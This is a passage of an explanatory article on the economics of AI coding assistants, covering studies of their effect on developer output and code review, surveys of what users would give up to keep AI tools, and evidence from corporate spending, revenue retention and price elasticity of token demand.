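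Firms adopted the tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots took longer in some than in others. Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in firms that had adopted the tools with the change over the same months in firms that adopted later or never did. This method gives the right answer if both groups would have followed similar paths without the tools.

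After firms adopted agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and produced 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. Earlier assistants had much smaller effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. As in the trial with social scientists, the averages include people who did not use the tools.

The number of resolved issues rose slightly with agents, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the data ruled out one of more than 12%. To check whether the increase was small because developers had begun to take on bigger tasks, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no change in the average. There was also no clear evidence that firms had used the faster coding to cut staff. The estimates ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but they did not rule out a fall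 of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers.

The work was piling up in review. Average review time rose by 49%, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new results, which change the conclusion about finished work.

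| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for resolved issues is just above the highest value consistent with the August data. The difference may be due to five more months of better agents or to the change in the set of firms. Firms' finished tasks rose roughly a third as much as their lines of code, though the exact fraction is very uncertain. Headlines saying that agents produce more code but no more software are therefore out of date.

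The revision also suggests that firms moved people from coding to review. Woodruff reports estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Reviews still took longer, so the extra labour wasn't enough to keep up with the added work.

### Is the code worse?

Reviewers might be sending back more pull requests because agents write worse code. Pipeline Mag favours this explanation because pull requests had not grown in size, so reviewers did not have more to read in each one. But firms also changed their rules. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton in an interview that AI-generated code now needed senior approval, after such code had caused outages. Only one person could approve changes on that engineer's project, and that person looked at the work about once a week. Stricter reviewers send back more code even when its quality is the same, so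 we cannot tell from the share sent back whether the code got worse or the reviews got stricter.

There is little sign so far that customers receive buggier software. According to Woodruff, the November revision found no significant change in bug reports per developer. A few days earlier he had argued that most teams approve code unread when a lot of it arrives, but he withdrew the claim after seeing these results. He still cautioned, rightly it seems, that bug reports in Jira don't measure serious outages, on which the paper has no data. Firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering may also be more careful than most.

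Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in public repositories before and after agents arrived. Their testing habits improved somewhat, and their pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, the opposite of what happened in the firms. But reviews changed in the same way in repositories without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause.

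In firms, then, the main measured cost of imperfect AI code is the time people spend checking it. The firm that buys the assistant pays for that time, which counts of lines or commits don't include.

### How far to trust the two studies

Neither study assigned tools at random. Demirer and colleagues tested for the resulting bias by applying their method to Docker, a tool without AI that developers use to package software. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if all of that is bias, it is small next to the 109% increase for supervised agents, but releases rose by only 20%, so a much smaller bias would matter there. The comparison with the previous year adds further bias, because adopters in 2025 also had better chatbots than their matched developers had in 2024. Both biases would make the tools look more useful than they are.

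Other faults work in the opposite direction, making the release figures understate the gain. Many teams release on a fixed schedule, and a monthly release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release. The figures also leave out most developers, because they had made no release in the weeks before adoption. Software also takes time to finish. Releases rose gradually over the 30 weeks studied and may have kept rising afterwards.

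The GitHub study covers only public work. Microsoft's records for November 2025 show that the public traces identified only 24% of the people who used agents working alone. The people identified did 73% of their agent work in public, so the data cover them fairly well, but they reveal little about developers who write only private company code. This gap is the strongest reason to read the two studies together, because Chen and Stratton's firms do mostly the kind of work that the GitHub data miss. Gains shrank at those firms too. Neither study measures what the finished software was worth. An internal tool that nobody outside the firm sees may be worth more than a popular app, and a resolved issue may be a trivial correction.

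Jellyfish, which has a commercial interest in measuring developers, offers another reason why the amount of finished work may understate AI's benefit. Many firms first used AI on low-risk jobs such as old bugs and maintenance, and some used the time saved to test more or tidy code. Such work might be useful in later years without producing a new feature now.

The tools have also improved since. After Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply among the first developers to adopt the tool. The GitHub data end in March 2026, and no comparable measurement exists for the agents that firms are buying at the end of 2026.

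### Will the bottleneck last?

Agents have begun to take on steps beyond writing code. Autocomplete only helped to write lines, but agents that work alone also open pull requests, so they increased pull requests by twice as much as commits. The next step would be for AI to do more of the reviewing. In March 2026 nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had used AI review tools, but Pipeline Mag reports that the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the GitHub study's researchers expect better AI to ease the later steps. The rise in resolved issues between the two versions of Chen and Stratton's paper may be an early sign that this is happening.

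There are also reasons to expect the review bottleneck to last. Woodruff points out that people who already knew the code carried out 83% of reviews in the November data. Firms can't buy that knowledge the way they buy tokens, and new employees need time to acquire it. If agents write most of the code, fewer people may learn it. Firms could shorten reviews by approving changes that nobody understands, and for a while the figures would look the same as if reviewing had become easier.

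Even with faster review, somebody would still have to decide what to build, agree on it with other teams and find out whether customers want it. Demirer and colleagues see a possible example of this in the app stores, where developers released far more apps but users did not respond.

Even the size of the recent improvement is in doubt. Pipeline Mag describes a later version of the GitHub study, with more than 500,000 developers, in which the effect is 240% on commits and 80% on projects, but still 30% on releases. If those figures are right, coding rose much further with no measurable further gain in releases.

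Chen and Stratton simulated both possibilities. According to Woodruff, they found that output of finished software would rise by 58% by 2031 and then level off if review improved only at its present pace, but would rise by 341% if review sped up as fast as coding. Small changes in the model's assumptions could change these figures a lot, but the gap between them shows how much output depends on the steps people do. The most likely outcome is in between, since AI can already do part of the reviewing but most of the steps after review have changed little.

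### What the buyer is paying for

A coding assistant supplies code, which is an input to finished software. On the November figures, a manager who treats 44% more code as 44% more software would overestimate the tool's contribution about threefold. Even the 13.7% rise in resolved issues may overstate the gain, because the firm had presumably thought the additional tasks less urgent, like the forty additional dashboards. On the other hand, these counts leave out the value of time that developers save and spend on better testing.

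An AI coding assistant can be worth its price even if it contributes much less than it seems to. For the invented firm, a 2% gain in useful output would cover the subscription. The risk of overpaying is greater under usage-based billing. In the worked case, a firm that had already doubled its code could buy unlimited tokens and gain only another 1.4 percentage points in releases, while its reviewers fell further behind.

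## What would users give up to keep their coding assistants?

Counts of code and finished tasks measure what a coding assistant helps to produce, but not what that output is worth in dollars. Economists can instead ask users how much they value the assistant itself. The answers include benefits that these counts leave out, such as less tedious work, but they depend heavily on how researchers ask. In surveys from 2026, the median monthly value of AI tools ranges from about $11 for ordinary American users to 29% of a month's salary for technical workers.

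### How researchers ask

The simplest method is to ask people the most they would pay for an assistant (willingness to pay, or WTP) or the least they would accept to do without one (willingness to accept, or WTA). Few people have thought about this, and they lose nothing by answering carelessly or exaggerating.

A yes-or-no offer is easier to answer because it resembles an ordinary purchase. The researcher picks an amount at random for each person and asks whether they would accept it to give up the product. One answer reveals little, since someone who refuses $50 might want $51 or $5,000. The method therefore needs a large sample, with enough people at each amount for the shares who refuse to form a demand curve. If 60% refuse $10 and 30% refuse $100, about 30% of users value the product at between $10 and $100. If the offer is hypothetical, people still have nothing at stake.

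Some designs use real money and make an honest answer the buyer's best choice. The best known is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, proposed in 1964. A buyer states the most they would pay, and the researcher draws a price at random. If that price is no higher than the stated amount, the buyer pays it and gets the product. Otherwise there is no sale.

An assistant for the invented firm's ten developers is worth $10,000 a month to the firm. If the firm states $6,000 and the researcher draws a price of $8,000, it misses a purchase that would have left it $2,000 better off. If it states $12,000 and the researcher draws $11,000, it must buy at a loss of $1,000. Stating $10,000 avoids both mistakes. For WTA the method works in reverse, so owners state the least they would take and give up the product if the drawn offer is at least that high.

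Honest answers can still be wrong. A firm that overestimates how much time an assistant saves will honestly state too high a price.

### Why people ask for more than they would pay

People usually want much more money to give something up (their willingness to accept, or WTA) than they would pay to get it (their willingness to pay, or WTP). In the simplest theory, the two differ only by the price the user already pays. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls the gap found in practice well established and cites a 2002 review of studies of it by Horowitz and McConnell.

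Income limits what people can pay to keep an assistant but not what they can ask for to give it up, which is one reason the two amounts differ. A student who relies on an assistant might be unable to spend more than $50 a month on it and still refuse $300 to do without it. This matters most for goods with no close substitute, because the student could not use the $300 to buy something similar.

Another reason is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler showed this in 1990 by giving coffee mugs to randomly chosen participants. The owners typically asked for about twice as much as the others offered. People may also ask for a high price out of habit, because it is a sensible way to start bargaining.

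The Stanford lab uses willingness to accept (WTA) because its respondents already have the tools, and it considers WTA the right measure of welfare in that case. But a company setting prices needs to know willingness to pay (WTP). If a user would refuse $300 to give up an assistant but could pay only $50 for it, a seller can collect at most $50.

### What Americans want in return for giving up AI

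The lab surveyed American users of generative AI through Prolific, an online panel, in July 2025 (1,491 people) and March 2026 (2,000 people, of whom it kept 1,908). It hypothetically offered each person one amount ($1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500) to go without AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month.

It then fitted a smooth curve to the answers. The probability that a user accepts an offer of p dollars is

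Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)),

where α and β are numbers that the lab estimates from the data. The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept, which is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals between $0 and $500. The mean therefore counts anyone who wants more than $500 as wanting exactly $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98 | $124.50 |
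| Median WTA per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| US adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The $172 billion total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. Using the March median instead would give $11.40 × 115 million × 12, or about $16 billion. The difference shows that most of the total comes from a minority who gave high answers. The median doesn't give a better estimate, though, because large gains by a few people do add to the total.

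If the lab spread its offers evenly, about 270 survey respondents saw each price, and the 12 percent who refused $500 were only about 33 people.

The published mean and median are enough to recover the fitted curve, with β at about 0.41. On this curve, 29% of users want more than $100 a month, and the part of their valuations above $100 contributes $86 of the $124.50 mean. The total therefore changes a great deal with the treatment of high answers:

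| Method, March 2026 | Value per user per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $11.40 | $16 billion |
| Mean, counting nobody above $100 | $38 | $53 billion |
| Mean, counting nobody above $500 (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| Mean, counting nobody above $1,000 | $201 | $278 billion |

With β below 1, the mean has no upper limit, so it keeps rising as the cap rises. The lab calls its $500 cap conservative because some people would want more than that, but the fitted curve implies that 17% of users would refuse $500, when only 12% did. A curve of the same form through the published median and the observed 12% would give a mean of about $100 and a total of about $138 billion. The data support a total in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars much better than any particular figure.

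The growth rate also depends on the choice of average. Total surplus rose by about half between the two surveys if calculated from the mean, but about fourfold using the median. The median-based figure is less certain because the lab gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another. Both averages rose, however, and a smaller survey in late 2024 had found a median of $0.52. The lab expects any exaggeration to be similar in each survey, so it considers the changes more informative than the levels.

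In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab surveyed another 2,000 people. The total value to users had reached $183 billion, but the average per user had fallen slightly since March. All of the growth therefore came from new users, and the number of users must have risen by more than 6%. The fall in the average may be due to chance, or the newest users may value AI less than earlier ones did.

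These figures are for all generative AI tools, and most people use them as chatbots. In March, 83% of respondents used AI to look for information, while 40% used it for technical help, a category that combines mathematics, programming and data analysis. People who used it for technical help were 6 percentage points less likely to accept an offer, after adjusting for other differences. The median value was also $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users. A professional developer who uses an agent every day probably values AI far more than the typical respondent does, but we can't tell from the survey how much more.

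It also can't show what a single product is worth. A developer might want $1,000 to give up every AI tool but only $20 to switch from Claude Code to Codex. The lab found no significant difference between the valuations of people who used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggested that the typical user could easily replace one tool with another. The wording may also have confused some respondents. The paper describes an offer to give up "all AI tools", but the wording in the questionnaire was "any AI tool". Anyone who took this to mean just one tool would have accepted less money.

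The lab told respondents to count subscriptions that their employer paid for, and a quarter said they had a paid subscription. Someone whose employer pays saves nothing by giving up AI, so the employer's bill must be subtracted from their WTA to find the joint surplus of user and employer. This subtraction would change the Stanford total only a little, but it matters much more for coding assistants, which employers usually buy.

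### What technical workers say they would sacrifice

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, a group much closer to the market for coding assistants. More than a third were academics or PhD students, a quarter were software engineers, and most of the rest were other researchers, founders or managers. Half regularly used Claude Code, but the questions covered AI tools in general.

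METR asked people three questions about the value of their work: how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they could have produced without AI. The median answers implied that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They thought it had made their tasks 3 times as fast, which fits METR's view that people use AI to take on extra, less valuable tasks.

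METR then asked people what they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of a month's salary. For someone who earns $150,000 a year, that is $3,625, about 18 times the price of a $200 subscription and more than 300 times the Stanford median.

The figure looks consistent with the answers about value. If AI makes a person's work 1.4 times as valuable, losing the AI would cut that value by 1 − 1/1.4, or 29%. At 2 times, the cut would be 50%. A freelancer whose income is proportional to the value of their work might therefore give up that share of it to keep the AI. But employees usually receive the same salary for a month without AI, so their employer bears most of the loss.

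METR considers the evidence weak, partly for this reason. People also differ in how much they need their next dollar, so a share of salary doesn't translate directly into the value of work. The salary data were also poor, because METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each person's base pay from their employer and location and checked only some of the estimates. The answers varied so widely that some people offered more than their estimated wage.

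METR calls its measure willingness to accept (WTA), but also describes the question as asking what people would personally pay to keep access. Giving up salary is a payment, so the question may not measure WTA. The answers should be closer to willingness to pay and, if anything, lower than true WTA.

An employee's answer can also exceed the tool's value to the firm. Someone who loses AI while their colleagues keep it may fear looking slow and missing a promotion, and each employee would pay to avoid that. But if the whole team lost AI together, nobody would fall behind the others, so adding up the individual answers would overstate what the team gains.

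The sample probably pushes the figures up too. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in METR's earlier trial had overestimated their speed. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could find public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

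Hale (2026), in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*, reported on a survey that asked developers to choose between unlimited AI and a 10% raise in 2027. For a developer who earns $150,000, the raise is worth $1,250 a month before tax. If tax takes 35%, about $810 is left, enough for four $200 subscriptions. A developer who is free to buy an assistant would therefore usually do better to take the raise and subscribe.

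Choosing the AI makes sense for someone who would use far more than those subscriptions allow, or whose employer forbids personal accounts. Others may have chosen it because the choice was hypothetical. The offer was also for unlimited use, so a developer whose employer already provides an assistant would gain only the extra use. Even if a large majority chose the AI, that would not show that having an assistant is worth 10% of salary.

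### When people have to pay

Anthropic's trial with social scientists recorded real purchases, unlike the hypothetical ones above. 송 reports that after the two free months of Claude Max ended, 31% of the treated group paid for the plan, compared with 14% of the control group.

The researchers chose at random who got free access, so the difference of 17 percentage points is a fair estimate of how free access affected later purchases. People may have learned what the tool could do for them, or they may have built their work around it and found it hard to stop. Either way, this is a problem for surveys of people who haven't tried a coding agent, because two months of use may change their valuations a great deal.

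Since 31% of the treated group paid the price of $100 a month, the group's average willingness to pay was at least $31 a month. The true average is probably higher, because some buyers would have paid more and those who didn't buy may still have valued the product at, say, $60. After six months, 46% of the treated group regularly used a coding agent, so at least 15% did so without having paid for Claude Max. They may have had a cheaper plan, a competing product or access through their university. Some of those who did pay may have used research funds, in which case the purchase shows what they would spend from a grant, not what they would spend of their own money.

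The participants were also an unusual group. MIT's recruitment notice promised half of them two months of Claude Code, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have attracted researchers curious about AI. But the randomised groups excluded the 248 researchers who already used coding agents and probably valued them most. Anthropic also found that regular use of coding agents among the social scientists it surveyed rose from 20% in March to 40% in October, so a measurement from the spring would have been out of date by the autumn.

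Software developers who turned down the later paid trial by Becker and colleagues also gave up money to keep using AI. But the low pay probably put some of them off too, so we can't infer from their refusals how much the assistant was worth to them.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran an experiment that used the stricter method. Participants designed simple computer games by writing instructions for a coding agent that used Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Other participants then said how much they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the basic version it came from, under a payment rule that made an honest answer the best one. They offered an average of $0.37 for games people had designed with the agent and $0.47 for games AI had designed on its own.

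The experiment put a price on the games, not on the coding agent. Its closest measure of the agent's value was what designers would pay to do a design task instead of skipping it. They offered $0.41 on average, and 92% offered something. But skipping the task also meant losing the bonus, which was whatever a player would pay for the game. Much of the $0.41 may therefore reflect the bonus they expected, although most of them also said they enjoyed the work. To value the agent itself, Conlon and Schwardmann would have had to offer the same task with and without it and measure what people would pay for the difference.

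Their results also show that people can misjudge an AI's value even when they answer honestly. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateur designers expected players to pay 9 cents less for its games than for their own, and professionals expected 17 cents less. Players actually paid more for the AI's games than for either group's. The researchers had rewarded accurate predictions, so the designers had a reason to answer honestly. Developers asked to price a coding assistant may similarly overvalue or undervalue it.

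### What a sound study would need

No study has yet measured how much employers would need to be paid to give up their coding assistants. METR proposes asking employers this question. It also suggests actually taking away access for a month with some probability, and asking about other work tools for comparison. If people say they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI but also 30% to keep their calendar software, the 29% figure is much weaker evidence of AI's value than it seems.

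A study could use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism to measure how much firms value coding assistants. Each manager would state the least the firm would accept for one team to go without them for a month. The researchers would then draw an offer at random. If it was at least the amount the manager had stated, they would pay the firm that offer and switch off the team's access. They would have to decide whether the team could still use ordinary chatbots, because a developer who can paste code into ChatGPT loses less. They would also have to prevent developers from using personal accounts.

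The random offers would let researchers check the managers' judgment. Suppose 40 managers each ask for $8,000. Those who draw $10,000 lose access and those who draw $6,000 keep it, so chance decides which of these teams go without. The researchers could then compare the two groups' finished work. If going without assistants reduced a team's output by only $3,000 on average, the managers had overvalued the tool, or they valued something the measure of work left out, such as keeping their developers happy.

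A month may be the wrong length of time. A team could postpone the tasks for which it most needs AI until access returns, which would make the assistant look less valuable than it is. Its developers might also struggle at first because they are out of practice at writing code by hand, which would make the assistant look more valuable than it is. The Stanford lab says of its own survey that the compensation for a whole year without AI might be more than 12 times the monthly amount. Some teams would therefore need to go without AI for longer, though fewer firms would agree to that.

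Researchers can limit the expense by carrying out only some of the offers, as long as nobody knows in advance which ones. For example, they could offer each of 349 workers $3,625 to go a month without AI, then pick one in 20 at random and carry out the offer only for them. If half of those picked had accepted, about nine people would lose access, and the payments would total roughly $32,000. Paying whole teams would cost more, but far less than a large firm spends on coding assistants in a year.

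## What do customers pay, and how do they react to price?

What companies now spend on coding assistants is better evidence of the tools' value to them than survey answers, because survey respondents lose nothing by exaggerating. Anthropic says companies that use Claude Code spend an average of $150 to $250 per developer a month. A careful buyer would pay that only if the tool seemed worth at least as much, but not all buyers in 2026 were careful. At least one large company ranked its staff by how many tokens they used. Current spending also shows little about how buyers would respond to lower prices, since they might use more, switch to another model or keep the savings.

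### Bills per developer

Writing code is an expensive use of AI. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) reports that companies pay an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise account not used for coding. They pay an average of at least twice that per user for Claude Code.

| Measure | Dollars per person per month |
|---|---|
| GitHub business seat | 19 or 39 |
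| Individual Claude subscription | 20 to 200 |
| Claude Enterprise, users who don't code | under 75 on average |
| Claude Code in companies | 150 to 250 on average |
| Claude Code at $30 a day for 20 days | 600 |

The last row is high but not extreme, since a tenth of Claude Code's company users spend $30 or more per active day. If these users are active as often as everyone else, they account for at least $3 of the $13 daily average, or 23% of total spending.

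A vendor of gateway software, which passes a firm's requests to AI models and records the cost, measured lower spending of about $92 per active user a month from May 2025 to April 2026. The vendor's customers had chosen to buy a tool for managing their AI use, so they are not a random sample of firms. The period also begins well before the newest agents appeared, so the figure is probably too low for late 2026.

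A company's total spending on AI is hard to convert into a cost per developer. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reports that Salesforce expected to spend $300 million on Anthropic's tokens in 2026. That would buy tokens for 100,000 developers at $250 each a month, but a software company may also use tokens in the products it sells.

An even larger figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), in which a consultant says a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story doesn't name the client, and the amount is hard to believe. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter. That is about $1.6 billion a month in the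 first quarter and $3.9 billion in the second. The client's spending would have been between an eighth and a third of an average month's revenue, depending on the quarter.

### What a bill reveals

Economists infer what something is worth to people from what those people choose to buy, a method called revealed preference. The invented firm with ten developers pays $2,000 a month for its assistant, so anyone who sees the bill can infer that the firm values the assistant at $2,000 a month or more, but not that it would have paid $10,000.

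What we can infer about value from a customer's bill depends on how the seller charges. Under usage-based billing, a firm that controls its own use keeps buying tokens until the last ones are worth only what they cost. A flat-rate subscriber has no reason to stop there. If a subscriber pays $200 and uses tokens that would cost $2,000 through the API, we can infer only that the plan is worth at least $200 to them, because they might have used far fewer tokens if they had paid for each one.

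The reasoning also assumes that the person who decides how much to use is the one who pays. Suppose one of the invented firm's developers runs a $40 agent session that saves 15 minutes. At $100 an hour, that time is worth $25, so the firm loses $15, while the developer has less work to do and pays nothing. An administrator can cap the developer's spending, but a cap blocks useful sessions as well as wasteful ones.

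Customers may be paying partly for the assistant to fix its own mistakes. Entelligence AI, a startup quoted by The Next Web, claims that companies use 44% of their tokens to fix bugs that their AI created. Entelligence sells AI code review, so it benefits if people believe this. A well-informed buyer would allow for such repairs when deciding whether the tool was worth its price. But a firm that measured output by token use would count both the bug and its repair as output.

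### Leaderboards, overruns and trials

Amazon had an internal leaderboard, Kirorank, that tracked employees' token use. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that employees ran AI agents excessively to improve their ranking, which pushed up costs, and that Amazon then shut the leaderboard down. These employees benefited from using tokens even if the work produced was worthless, so a firm's token use can rise without any matching benefit to the firm. The case doesn't show how much of Amazon's use was wasted, and a firm can remove a bad incentive while keeping the tool.

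Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, according to a report by The Information cited by The Next Web. That is three times the planned rate if Uber meant to spread the budget evenly over the year. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, told a podcast that Uber could not measure any resulting rise in productivity or in the number of projects.

The overrun by itself shows only that Uber's forecast was wrong. Employees may have found more good uses for AI than the company expected, or nobody may have been tracking the spending. Macdonald's remark is stronger evidence against the spending, but a real gain can be too small for one company to measure. Even with data from hundreds of firms, Chen and Stratton found only a borderline significant rise in finished tasks. The Next Web suggests that the tools' net effect could be negative, but neither company's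 experience shows this.

Firms may also spend more than they immediately get back because they are testing a tool. Suppose a firm considers a three-month trial for $6,000. It sees a 10% chance that the assistant is worth $10,000 a month and a 90% chance that it is worth nothing. The expected benefit during the trial is only $3,000, half the price. But if the assistant proves useful, the firm will gain $8,000 a month after paying for it, or $96,000 over the following year. A 10% chance of that is worth $9,600, which more than covers the expected $3,000 loss on the trial, so the trial makes sense. If ten such firms ran trials, they would spend $60,000 and on average get $30,000 of benefit during them. Using that spending to measure the benefit so far would overestimate it by a factor of two.

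Purchases driven by fashion are harder to detect. A manager may buy AI to reassure investors or keep up with competitors, and the purchase can do that even if developers get nothing from it. According to The Next Web, the corporate trend of 2026 is "tokenmaxxing", the use of token consumption as a proxy for productivity. Such spending should fall once managers ask for results, as some already had by the middle of the year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios.

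Axios also reports that in a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. The survey covers every use of AI, so it is only weak evidence about coding. A saving of less than 10% could also be worthwhile, depending on what the AI cost and how large the original costs were. And a firm that used AI to build more software with the same staff might report no saving.

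### Customers who buy more

What customers do after trying a product is better evidence than a first purchase. By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. More than 1,900 of them had passed $1 million and about 250 had passed $10 million. At $250 per developer a month, $100,000 a year would cover 33 developers and $10 million about 3,300. However, these figures include spending on Claude for all purposes, and some of the customers build it into their own products.

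Sacra calculates that the 11,900 customers provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue over those 12 months. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, roughly $230 each, or $19 a month. That is about what one person pays for the cheapest paid Claude plan, though many of these customers joined partway through the year.

Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%. Companies usually calculate this measure by taking the customers they had a year ago and comparing what those customers pay now with what they paid then:

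Net revenue retention = revenue now from last year's customers ÷ revenue last year from the same customers.

Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers are excluded. At 900%, last year's customers as a group are paying nine times what they paid then. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, had estimated only 140% in June, with an upper bound of 170%.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose from $1.38 billion in 2025 to $16.96 billion in 2026. If the 900% covers all customers and compares the same two quarters, last year's customers paid about $12.4 billion, or 73%, of the new total. Most of the growth would then have come from buyers who already knew the product, which suggests they found it at least somewhat useful.

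A few very large accounts can dominate the 900% figure, so a typical customer may not be paying nine times as much. If ten customers each paid $100 last year, and this year nine leave and the tenth pays $9,000, retention is 900%. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their share had fallen to 21% by the third quarter, so other customers' spending was growing faster.

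Retention also depends on how much a customer spent initially. A firm that spent $5,000 on a trial in 2025 and $45,000 on a modest rollout in 2026 has a retention rate of 900%, but it may have planned the rollout all along. Under usage-based billing, the rate also rises whenever employees use more tokens, even if they do so to rank higher on a leaderboard. High retention is thus good evidence of demand but weak evidence of how much surplus buyers receive.

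### What a lower price is worth

The surplus from a price cut depends on how much more people buy. Suppose the invented firm pays its $2,000 by usage and the price of tokens halves. As with the dashboards, the firm gains at least the $1,000 it saves on its old amount of use, and more if it buys additional tokens. This table assumes that the price elasticity of demand stays constant as the price falls.

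| Price elasticity | Change in use | New monthly bill | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| −0.5 | +41% | $1,414 | $1,172 |
| −1 | +100% | $2,000 | $1,386 |
| −2 | +300% | $4,000 | $2,000 |

The elasticity matters more to the seller than to the buyer. Between the top and bottom rows, the buying firm's gain doubles, but the seller's revenue quadruples. At an elasticity of −1, buyers spend the same amount whatever the price. A price cut reduces the seller's revenue if demand is less responsive than that, and raises it if demand is more responsive.

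A better model can lower the price of a task even if the price per token stays the same. According to Rijo, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. If the invented firm's demand had an elasticity of −1, it would run 67% more tasks for the same $2,000 and gain $1,022. If it ran no more tasks, its gain would be the $800 it saved, and the provider's revenue would fall by the same amount.

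These gains measure value only when the firm chooses carefully how many tokens to use. A firm with a fixed token budget of $2,000 would also buy twice as many tokens at half the price, so it would appear to have an elasticity of −1. But if the firm had copied that budget from a competitor, the extra tokens might be worth very little to it.

### Estimates for language models

The most careful estimates come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Demirer also worked on the GitHub study. The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers call hundreds of models through one API. The researchers used open-source models, which many companies can host, so buyers see the same model at several prices. They estimated how each host's daily tokens varied with its price, after adjusting for features such as its speed:

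log(tokens) = β × log(price) + other features + fixed effects.

Here β is the elasticity. The fixed effects remove differences that have nothing to do with price, and the estimate depends heavily on which ones the researchers include. Adjusting only for the date gave an elasticity of −0.55, but better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which hides some of the effect of price. Comparing hosts of the same model gave −1.08. The preferred version, which also removed lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, gave −1.11. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a 95% interval from about −0.68 to −1.54, so the elasticity could be on either side of −1.

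Even an elasticity of −1.11 would not show that cheaper AI makes buyers spend more on AI in total. Suppose two companies host the same model and each serves 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10% and its use rises to 112 million, but 10 million of the extra 12 million tokens come from its rival. Total use rises by only 1%, while the average price falls by about 5%. The elasticity is about −1.1 for the company that cut its price but only −0.2 for the two together.

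Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller, though they did not estimate it directly. If they are right, a general price cut would reduce total spending in the short run. That would be evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient technology increases total use of a resource. For AI, the paradox would mean that halving the computing needed for a task more than doubles the number of tasks.

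Part of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to a cheaper host, rather than from buyers' decisions. The estimates also cover all kinds of work, leave out the closed models that dominate professional coding, and describe only day-to-day reactions. A firm that would ignore a price cut this week might build a new product around cheap tokens over the next two years. The researchers acknowledge that the long-run response could be much larger, which would fit the enormous growth in use.

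*State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, also finds that overall demand responds little to price. However, it reports that use of some very cheap models rose sharply as developers used them for far more tasks. That might be a Jevons paradox for those models, but it is hard to separate the effect of a low price from that of speed or other attractions by comparing models.

### Switching models or using more AI

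The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold over about two years, but the average price that OpenRouter customers paid per token hardly changed in 2025 because they moved to better models. Programmers chose the most capable models of any group. In late 2025 their models averaged 0.51 on an index of intelligence, compared with 0.32 for models used for translation. Programmers therefore received much of the benefit of falling prices as better models at a similar price, and the price elasticity of demand for a single model doesn't measure that benefit.

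Anthropic's releases show this kind of replacement. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one, while use of OpenAI's and Google's main models hardly changed. By contrast, use of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI, grew without an immediate fall in the use of other models, and total use on OpenRouter rose unusually fast. Demirer and colleagues only compared use before and after each release, so another event at the same time, such as a large new app joining OpenRouter, could have caused the change.

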